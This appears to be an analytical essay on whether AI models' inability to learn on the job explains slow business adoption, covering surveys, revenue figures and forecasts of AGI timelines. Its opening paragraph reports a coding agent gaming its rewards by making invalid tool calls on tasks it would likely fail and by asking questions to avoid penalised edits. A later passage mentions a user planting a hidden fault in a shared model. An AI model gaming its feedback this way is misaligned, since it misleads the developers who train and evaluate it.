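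User feedback can also reward the wrong behaviour. Cursor at first discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid call to a tool, such as one for reading files. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a bad score. Later it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalised for code it had not written. Cursor's engineers noticed both problems and changed the rewards.

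Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than an automatic grader because they are trying to get something done. This is true only of mistakes that users notice. Suppose the accounts department's model gets 50 of 1,000 payments wrong and the supervisor catches ten. If the developer treats silence as approval, the other 990 payments enter the pool as good examples, although 40 of them (about 4%) are wrong. Adding more firms with equally attentive supervisors would supply more examples, but about 4% of those would still be wrong. Pooling averages out random errors in feedback, but it does not correct a mistake that most people miss or a general preference for flattering answers.

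A bad update to the shared model affects every copy, whereas a clerk's bad habit affects only that clerk's work. Patel also worries that a user could plant a hidden fault in the model. A developer can reduce both risks by testing each version and releasing it to a few customers first, though this makes each round of learning take longer.

Delayed feedback also causes problems for the training method. Cursor's method works properly only if users are responding to actions taken by the current model or one very close to it. Users usually respond to Composer's edits within an hour. But if a supplier complained about a late payment 60 days after the decision, a model updated every five hours would have changed 288 times by then. Wang and colleagues used a method that can learn from older versions' actions, but tested it on tasks that took minutes. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become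 rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result.

### Merging what the copies learned

In their interview, Patel and Sutskever both imagined copies that learn far more efficiently than today's models. Sutskever described a learner he compared to a 15-year-old. Patel suggested that if copies of it learned every job at once and combined what they knew, the result would in effect be superintelligent, even if nobody improved its learning algorithm. People cannot merge their minds in this way. Sutskever agreed that broad deployment could bring very rapid economic growth, but said the speed was hard to predict because the world is large and parts of it change at different rates.

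In his December 2025 essay, Patel describes billions of human-like intelligences that can "copy and merge all their learnings". He credits Millidge with a more specific version, in which specialised agents do jobs and bring their lessons back to a central model, which learns from them in batches.

Patel acknowledges that combining many separately updated sets of weights may be harder than updating one set. The two-weight model used earlier to explain forgetting shows why. Two copies of this model start with weights of (1, 1). The first learns to output 3 for the input (1, 0), which changes its weights to (3, 1). The second learns to output 4 for the input (1, 1), which changes its weights to (2, 2).

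| How the lessons are combined | Weights | First task (target 3) | Second task (target 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the two sets of weights | (2.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 4 |
| Add both changes to the original weights | (4, 2) | 4 | 6 |
| Train one model on both examples | (3, 1) | 3 | 4 |

Only joint training gets both answers right, but it requires the original examples, which a firm may not want to share. Merging the copies' weights instead would let the firm keep its records private, but no simple merging rule works in every case.

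### Would one company run away with the lead?

Patel thinks the race would be over if one company suddenly achieved full continual learning, and he accepts Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella's phrase for this, "game set match". But in December he expected progress to be gradual. He compared continual learning to in-context learning, which was already impressive in GPT-3 but is still improving years later. He expected rivals to use the first weak version, work out how it was done and soon build something slightly better.

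He also expected diminishing returns from deployment. The first 1,000 copies working as consultants would each learn a great deal, the next 1,000 would learn less, and the millionth might learn nothing important that the others hadn't. He suggested that performance might follow a power law in the number of copies. Suppose, using an assumed exponent, that the error rate is proportional to n^(−0.2), where n is the number of copies. A company with twice as many copies as its rival would then make 13% fewer errors, and one with ten times as many would make 37% fewer. These are real advantages, but a rival could make up for them with a better training method.

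Patel's last reason was that people had expected data from chatbot users and synthetic data to give the leader a growing advantage, yet competition had only become fiercer. Sutskever also expects rivals to catch up, and thinks they will specialise. One company might be best at litigation, for example, and others would not want to invest in gaining the same experience. Patel objected that the first company with such a learner could assign a copy to every job. Sutskever called this a valid argument but said his strong intuition was that it would not happen, which leaves the objection largely unanswered.

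By August 2026, Patel himself was arguing much of the case against gradual gains. He writes that the returns to being ahead "will accelerate", because the best model attracts more users with harder work, and their feedback improves it further. Rivals can copy a training method, but they do not have the leader's records. Patel also expects companies to release their best models sooner. Anthropic used Mythos internally for about four months before releasing it. In a race to learn from deployment, that delay would mean lost experience.

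The August argument is strongest for work with many rare but important cases, such as driving, where even a very large fleet keeps encountering new ones. It is weaker for common office skills, which a medium-sized fleet could learn in days. Rivals can also train on the answers of the leader's model to recover some of what it has learned.

Patel also argued in August that switching costs could let developers charge more, because replacing a model that has months of experience with a firm would be like dismissing an experienced employee and training a new one. This depends on knowledge specific to the firm, which pooling barely helps with. That knowledge would also have to be in the weights, since a firm could take written notes to another provider. Switching costs would also help every developer keep its existing customers, including developers that are behind. They could therefore make AI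 companies more profitable without allowing one of them to take the whole market.

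## Does failure to learn explain slow adoption by companies?

Almost every company that has used AI so far has used models that learn little on the job. If Patel is right, these companies should have found it hard to give whole jobs to the models. *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025) seemed to confirm this. It reported that 95% of organisations were getting no return on generative AI, and that the main barrier was the tools' failure to learn. The 95% figure became widely known after Fortune covered it that August (Estrada, 2025, *MIT report*).

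### Where the 95% comes from

Challapally and colleagues belong to NANDA, an MIT project that develops ways for AI agents to find and work with one another. Between January and June 2025, they reviewed over 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. They counted a specialised tool as a success if users or executives said it had caused a marked and lasting improvement in productivity or profit. The table shows how many organisations reached each stage.

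| Stage | General chatbots, such as ChatGPT | Tools for a particular task |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 80% | 60% |
| Piloted | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented | 40% | 5% |

The famous 95% is every organisation outside the 5% in the last column. It includes the 40% that never looked at a specialised tool and another 40% that looked but did not run a pilot. A quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded.

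The report also describes the 5% inconsistently, in one place as the share of organisations getting any return and in another as the share of pilots "extracting millions in value". A tool that saves a firm $50,000 a year would meet the first description but not the second. And if 40% of organisations have successfully introduced a general chatbot, it is hard to believe that 95% get nothing from AI.

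Two other figures are also inconsistent with the table. Challapally and colleagues say that about 67% of tools from outside partners reached deployment, compared with about 33% of tools built in-house. Any mixture of the two should give a rate between 33% and 67%, but the table implies 25%. The difference may come from definitions of success, which they admit varied. They call the adoption figures "directionally accurate" because the figures come from interviews and not from company accounts. If the 5% is a share of the 52 organisations they interviewed, it represents two or three organisations.

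### Did firms blame a lack of learning?

Some interviewees made almost the same complaint as Patel. One said of AI tools, "It's useful the first week, but then it just repeats the same mistakes." Among executives, 66% wanted systems that learn from feedback and 63% wanted ones that retain context. For quick tasks such as emails, 70% of users preferred AI to a junior colleague, but for complex projects lasting several weeks, 90% preferred a person.

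The paper attributes the preference for human colleagues to memory and learning. But a project of several weeks also requires many correct steps in a row and someone to take responsibility for the result, so people might prefer a human colleague even if the AI had a perfect memory.

The answers also depended on the question. When Challapally and colleagues asked about barriers to expanding AI in general, the top answer was unwillingness to adopt new tools, followed by concerns about output quality. Learning was not among the five barriers they list. For critical work, they list four complaints about the tool, which are that it doesn't learn from feedback, needs too much context each time, can't be customised, and breaks in unusual cases and doesn't adapt. If respondents had to choose from that list, learning was bound to look important.

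General chatbots are the main counterexample. In early 2025 they retained little from one session to the next, yet organisations adopted them far more successfully than specialised tools. One corporate lawyer's firm had spent $50,000 on a contract-analysis tool, but she preferred ChatGPT for drafting because she could guide it and revise the result. She did not trust it with sensitive contracts, partly because it did not retain her clients' preferences. Her case suggests that a tool can be useful without memory, but that this limits what people will use it for.

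NANDA also had an interest in the report's conclusion. *The GenAI Divide* recommends agents with memory and names NANDA's own framework among those that will help decide which vendors succeed. Elsewhere, it calls organisational design the dominant barrier. The interviews are still evidence that many users want tools that learn, but they don't establish that failure to learn is the main reason pilots fail.

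### Adoption and profits in 2026

Larger surveys now give better evidence about adoption, though not about memory. In May and June, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people for the consulting firm McKinsey (*The state of AI in 2026*). Among companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40% were using AI agents at scale in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller companies stayed at 22%.

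Only 37% of respondents said AI had improved their organisation's operating profit at all, about the same as in 2025. That figure doesn't measure growth in existing gains, such as a rise from 1% to 4%, but the share reporting a significant effect of at least 5% also stayed the same, at about 6%.

Individuals were much more positive, and 80% said AI had made them more productive. Patel's argument could explain the difference, because the company still needs the employee who briefs the model each day. Another explanation is that employees save time but the company still organises work as before. Nearly three-quarters of the most successful 6% of companies had fundamentally redesigned their workflows, compared with a quarter of the others. This favours the second explanation, although some companies may have redesigned their work because AI was already succeeding.

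Many businesses have not got that far. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early autumn 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied. A chart in Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) puts it at 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees and 23.8% for those with 20 to 49. Older Census figures are much lower but not comparable, because the Bureau then asked only about AI used to produce goods or services.

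Even firms that use AI may use it very little. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. 69% of firms used AI, but the executives' own use averaged 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on jobs or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. At that rate, six months of use comes to 39 hours, or about one working week, and a new clerk would not learn much about a firm in that time either.

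### More code but fewer extra products

Programmers use AI far more heavily, so software is a better place to look for its effects. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared developers who had started using AI tools with similar ones who had not. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40%. Interactive agents brought the total gain to 140%, and autonomous agents brought it to 180%.

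The gains shrank as the work got closer to a finished product. The 180% increase in coding activity led to 50% more projects but only 30% more releases. The number of new apps rose moderately on four large app marketplaces, but overall app use did not increase.

Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human bottlenecks. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard formula with this elasticity shows the effect:

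Y = (½·A⁻³ + ½·H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Y is output, A is the work done with AI, and H is the work that people still do, such as deciding what to build and checking it. The equal weights are an assumption for illustration. If A and H both start at 1, so does Y. If A then rises by 180% to 2.8 and H stays the same, Y rises by only 24%. Even with unlimited A, Y could not rise by more than 26%.

The learning gap may cause part of this bottleneck. A reviewer may have to correct code because the agent did not retain the reason for one of the firm's unusual practices. But reviewers also look for ordinary bugs, and better learning would not give customers more time to use apps.

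Other estimates of the effect are smaller, even for the amount of code. According to the data page for *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), AI wrote about 29% of Python functions in the United States, but this raised code contributions by only 3.6%.

### What would each explanation predict?

The learning gap competes with several other explanations for slow adoption. Each predicts a different pattern.

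| Explanation | Where adoption should be slow | What should speed it up |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to learn | Work that relies on unwritten local knowledge | Tools that improve with correction |
| Unreliability | Long tasks, and tasks where mistakes are costly or hard to notice | Better models, even without memory |
| Integration | Firms with old or incompatible software | Connections to that software |
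| Data access | Firms with scattered or confidential records | Better records and permission to use them |
| Regulation | Health care, banking and other regulated industries | Clearer or looser rules |
| Works councils | Countries such as Germany, where elected employee bodies have a say | Agreements with employees |
| Management | Firms that keep their old procedures | Training and redesigned work |

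If failure to learn is the problem, adoption should be fastest where work needs little local knowledge, and to some extent it is. Challapally and colleagues found that AI tools succeeded at summarising calls, processing forms and writing repetitive code, but struggled with work that depended on a firm's complex internal logic or its own rules of thumb. Companies that had cut jobs because of AI had mostly cut them in customer support and administrative processing, which were already standardised and often outsourced.

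But these successful uses are also short, easy to check and simple to connect to other software, so unreliability and the difficulty of integration could also explain the pattern. Rapid adoption in programming likewise fits at least three of the explanations, because much of the local knowledge is in the code, programmers can test the results, and the agent can edit the text files directly.

Changes over time might help distinguish the explanations. ChatGPT and Claude both gained better memory features in 2025 and 2026, and large companies expanded their use of agents over roughly the same period. Yet the share of companies reporting higher profits did not rise. This is evidence against the learning explanation, but it is weak because the new features mostly store facts and preferences, and a firm may need a year or more to turn a better tool into profit.

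Independent evidence gives stronger support to unreliability as an explanation. In *OSWorld 2.0*, the best agents fully completed fewer than half of the long computer tasks. Each task was self-contained, so none required months of experience at a particular firm. The research organisation METR (2026) also found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 20% in early 2025. It began a new experiment that August, but more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR considers the new results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit. Developers' growing reluctance to work without AI suggests that better models can overcome a good deal of resistance without learning on the job.

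Integration and data access are also obstacles. One buyer told Challapally and colleagues that nobody would use a tool that did not connect to the company's sales software, and another said they could not risk mixing client data with someone else's model. Data access also affects learning, because even an excellent learning method will not help the accounts department's model if it has no access to the supervisor's corrections.

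Regulation alone does not keep firms from trying AI. In the Census figures that Kent Applied reports, AI use in health care and social assistance rose from 18.1% to 27.6%, faster than in business as a whole. But the survey counts any use, so it includes a clinic that drafts letters with AI even if the rules keep AI out of its treatment decisions.

The evidence on works councils is anecdotal. In a November 2026 newsletter, Mowshowitz quotes Ryan Petersen, chief executive of the freight company Flexport, as saying that a large European logistics company told him it could not use AI because of German works councils. The councils may be what prevents that company from using AI, but they can't explain slow adoption in American firms that don't have them.

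Patel rejects the idea that stodgy management keeps large companies from transforming their work, but some evidence suggests that it does. The best medium-sized companies that Challapally and colleagues studied took about 90 days to get from a pilot to full use, while large ones took at least nine months. Models don't learn more slowly when the customer is bigger, so the difference probably has more to do with approvals and old systems. Dean Ball of OpenAI, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, occasionally meets Fortune 100 companies that have no coding agents, so those companies cannot have discovered the agents' weaknesses by using them.

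Skills and costs also affect adoption. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its programme for small businesses, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). Of all respondents, 86% used AI and 77% said more training and resources would help. Only 18% of those using AI had fully integrated it into their core operations. In the McKinsey survey, one in five respondents said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI.

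### Firms are paying for AI anyway

Revenue is the main evidence against the view that firms are waiting for AI that learns. The companies have confirmed some of the figures below more clearly than others. "Annualised" revenue usually means one month's revenue multiplied by 12.

| Company and period | Revenue | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | $386 million | Company filing |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.59 billion | Company filing |
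| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | Company filing |
| Anthropic, October 2026, annualised | $81 billion | Company filing |
| OpenAI, start of 2026, annualised | About $20 billion | Confirmed by its finance chief |
| OpenAI, September 2026, annualised | Almost $50 billion | Press reports, not publicly confirmed |

Anthropic disclosed its figures before going public in November 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives the yearly and half-yearly figures, and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) gives the October figure.

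OpenAI's annualised revenue for September is less certain. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, first put it near $70 billion. Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026), which relies on an unnamed source, puts it at nearly $50 billion and attributes the difference mainly to an attempt to match Anthropic's accounting. Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners such as Amazon and OpenAI does not, so their totals are not directly comparable.

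Customers also seem to buy more as they gain experience with the models. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that a group of customers that spent $100 with Anthropic a year earlier now spends about $900. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that firms usually lose interest once a tool starts repeating its mistakes. The average could still hide many disappointed customers, because Anthropic's five largest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue. The growth also comes largely from Claude Code, and programming is the work in which written records best make up for a lack of learning.

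None of this refutes Patel's original claim that the models of June 2025 would not transform the economy if progress stopped. Progress continued, and companies now pay for much better models. Those models still learn little on the job, yet Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier. Very large demand therefore does not require models that learn on the job.

Demand for AI is large, but AI has not yet transformed companies. More than half of the Fortune 500 each spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, but that may be less than one employee costs them. Anthropic's annualised revenue of $81 billion would pay 810,000 workers $100,000 each. The work AI does could be worth much more than its price, but there is little sign yet of AI replacing workers on a large scale. In 2025, 32% of McKinsey's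 survey respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had. Patel's prediction of limited change has been right so far, although his explanation for it is less certain.

### How much can the learning gap explain?

Figures from Challapally and colleagues suggest that in mid-2025, about 95 of every 100 organisations had no successful specialised tool. Of these 95, about 40 had never looked at one, 40 had looked but not run a pilot, and 15 had run a pilot that failed. A firm has to use a tool for a while to find out first-hand that it doesn't improve. Even if every failed pilot failed for this reason, the learning gap would directly explain only 15 of the 95 cases.

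The true number could be higher if the lack of memory put off some of the 40 organisations that looked at tools and went no further. It could also be lower, since unreliability and poor integration must have caused some of the failed pilots. Either way, the learning gap probably explains only a minority of slow adoption.

Failure to learn may do much more to explain why firms that already use AI every day still keep a person in each job. These firms have dealt with the obstacles to getting started, but their employees still have to supply context and catch repeated mistakes. Surveys don't measure this well because they mostly count firms that use a tool, not jobs that a firm has handed over completely to AI.

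## How many years would the gap add?

Even a lasting learning gap would not delay AGI if something else took longer to solve. The delay depends on three dates:

delay = max(0, min(L, S) − R)

L is the year when models can learn on the job as people do. S is the year when substitutes, such as notes and advance training, become good enough to make that unnecessary. R is the year when everything else AGI needs is ready. Suppose R is 2030. If L is 2032 and no substitute works, the gap adds two years. If S is 2029, the gap adds nothing. It also adds nothing if R is 2035 instead. Most published forecasts give only one of these dates.

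### Dates for learning on the job

In June 2025, Patel said he would take an even bet on 2032 for AI that learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. For example, after six months as his video editor, such an AI would understand his channel and preferences as well as a human editor would. He chose 2028 for AI that could prepare a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts, as well as a competent manager could in a week. That task needs less learning, so the four years between the two dates roughly indicate how much time he thought the gap would add, although AGI requires much more than doing taxes.

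One *AI 2027* author replied below the essay that AI would probably reach roughly the level of the tax task in early 2028, and gave a 50% chance that it would learn on the job by the end of that year. On those dates, the gap would add less than a year.

Other forecasts use different definitions:

| Forecaster | What would arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas | Continual learning, solved "in a satisfying way" | 2026 |
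| Amodei, February 2026 | Continual learning | Good chance within a year or two |
| Patel, December 2025 | Human-level continual learning | 5 to 10 years after a first version in 2026 |
| Sutskever, November 2025 | A system that learns as well as a person, then surpasses people | 5 to 20 years |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | Agents that can work like an employee or intern | About a decade |

Karpathy's estimate of a decade covers several missing abilities, not L alone. He has also become more impressed with agents since then. According to the podcast host Wiblin (2026), Karpathy called them "slop" that October, but two months later described them as "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession". He was praising programming tools, not giving a new date for an agent that a firm could hire.

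The delay could also be longer if the gap is still open when growth in computing power slows. Patel pointed out in June 2025 that the computing power used to train leading models had been growing more than fourfold a year, and that limits on chips, electricity and money would end this growth by about 2030. If closing the gap took one more fourfold increase after that, and growth had slowed to 30% a year, the increase would take just over five years instead of one.

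### The 2026 predictions in December

Douglas's prediction has only a few weeks left. Whether it fails depends on what counts as "satisfying". A reasonable standard is that a supervisor can correct the model as they would a clerk, with no engineer involved. In month six, the model should still apply the lesson, including to a new supplier, without having lost other important skills. It should also clearly outperform a copy that lacks its experience.

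No company appears to have shown a product that meets this standard. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) reported on 2 December that the models businesses use do not learn continuously and need repeated guidance, like new employees. The start-up it covers has a commercial interest in the problem, since its software learns a firm's habits and uses them to refine prompts before they reach the main model. But Patel (2026) made a similar complaint on 24 November in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, saying that GPT-6 could solve the famous Millennium Prize problems in mathematics but "can't be my video editor".

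The memory features in ChatGPT and Claude would meet a looser standard that only required remembering facts and preferences. But earlier versions already did this to some extent, so by that standard the prediction would have been an easy one.

Patel's prediction for 2026 has done better. In December 2025, he wrote that AI companies would probably release something they called continual learning, and that it would be real but partial progress. Cursor's frequent retraining of its coding agent fits the description of partial progress, but Cursor calls it real-time reinforcement learning. OpenAI and Anthropic call their features memory. The clearest example sold as continual learning comes from Trajectory, a start-up that retrains other developers' models. According to Inc. Russia, it has 18 employees, and its customers include Nvidia and the legal AI company Harvey. Patel's prediction came true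 if a start-up like Trajectory counts, but probably not if he meant the leading AI companies.

Douglas and his colleague Bricken told Patel in 2025 to expect reliable computer-use agents by the end of 2026. A user would say "Go do my taxes", and the agent would collect the documents, ask about borderline expenses and submit the form. This prediction also looks too early, because the best agents still often fail the long tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*. Those failures have little to do with learning a particular job, so they suggest that R is also some way off. If it is, closing the learning gap would not bring AGI immediately.

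### Longer tasks with fixed weights

METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the time horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By May 2026, METR had added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. That is at least a 270-fold increase over GPT-4 in about three years, and none of these models updated its weights while in use.

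A model with a 16-hour horizon fails half the tasks of that length, so a firm could not leave it unsupervised. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks. In March it corrected its method, which lowered the January figures for recent models by up to 20%.

A sceptic can reply that such tasks require little local knowledge. They come with instructions and the necessary files, so a skilled person could start one on their first day. Sixteen hours is also only two working days, too short to show whether a model would benefit from six months at a firm. Wiblin considers the gap between such clean tasks and messy real work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. Attempts to measure this gap have used simulated vending machines, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

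The reply gets weaker as the tasks get longer. Six months of work is about 1,000 hours, or six doublings from 16 hours. At METR's January estimate of 89 days per doubling, that would take about 18 months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives a doubling time of roughly four months, which would make it two years. Counting from spring 2026, models would reach 1,000 hours between autumn 2027 and spring 2028. This extrapolates far beyond anything METR has measured. But hardly anyone could finish a 1,000-hour project, however clear the instructions, without using in month six what they learned in week one. If the trend continues that far, models will have some way to accumulate lessons, in weights or in notes. They might still lack the unwritten knowledge that a video editor picks up from colleagues.

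### Closed, bypassed or still open

| Case | What AI could automate | What it could not | Forecasts that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap closes by about 2028 | Office jobs that depend on one firm's habits, if models have the other skills | Jobs that need other missing abilities | Douglas, Amodei, the *AI 2027* author |
| Other methods bypass it | Work with good records or checkable results, including much programming and perhaps AI research | At first, jobs that rely on unwritten local knowledge | Mowshowitz, Lambert, Amodei's alternative route |
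| It persists into the 2030s | Common tasks that repay advance training | Whole jobs in which someone must keep supplying context | Patel in 2025, Karpathy, most of Sutskever's range |

In the first case, the accounts department could leave the second supplier's invoice to the model. That could change office work quickly without changing the date of AGI. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI forecasting, thinks continual learning would increase adoption, help secure funding for much larger training systems by 2028–2030 and alarm the public by displacing workers, but he doesn't think it would bring AGI forward to 2026–2028. In his view, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can produce superhuman skill, but only in the narrow areas where developers apply it. AGI needs an equally powerful method that works in every area, and remembering a firm's suppliers doesn't provide one.

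In terms of the formula, Nesov thinks R comes later than L. He makes an exception for a system that could add skills by running this kind of reinforcement learning on itself, since that might supply the general method. His view rests partly on the leading models of late 2025. If the much stronger models of 2026 have brought R closer, the learning gap could become the last obstacle.

Patel now expects the second case. On 13 November, Patel (2026) predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps in 2027. Earlier in the year, he would probably have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He has dropped his objection that automated researchers could not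 solve a problem while lacking a child's ability to learn, though his remark about the video editor shows that he has not concluded that models learn well.

He now argues that AI research, like mathematics, has many results a program can check, so models could automate it first and then find better ways to learn. In *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), the research organisation Forethought accepts that weak sample efficiency would slow these automated researchers. But it would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the resulting burst of progress. It expects AI to learn as efficiently as a person by the end of that burst, and to automate most work in competitive industries within another year. These estimates start when AI already matches human researchers, a stage that Forethought thinks a lack of data could significantly delay.

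Much of the recent shift in forecasts followed a November METR study, which found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that, after the study, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, all think AI that outperforms human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Mowshowitz himself puts the chance of AI outperforming human AI researchers in 2027 below 50%.

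Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, describes two objections to the study: Anthropic removed a lot of data from the public version, and its spending on computing has grown even faster than its models' abilities. The study also covers well-specified tasks, which depend least on local knowledge. It is therefore better evidence that AI can speed up research than that AI can replace an accounts clerk.

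Demand for AI could be very large even in the third case. In December 2025, Patel expected models to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, after significant progress on continual learning but before they had automated all knowledge work. Anthropic and OpenAI already have a combined annualised revenue of about $130 billion, despite little progress on continual learning. AI companies could therefore keep growing for years while the gap remains.

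A forecaster can give a late date for AGI without expecting the learning gap to last. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gives 2040 as his median date for full automation. He puts the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Yet Erdil expects AI to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, by the end of 2027. An AI that could do this without practising each game beforehand would learn very quickly within a session. His later date for full automation may therefore depend more on physical work, or on AI retaining what it learns, than on whether AI can learn quickly.
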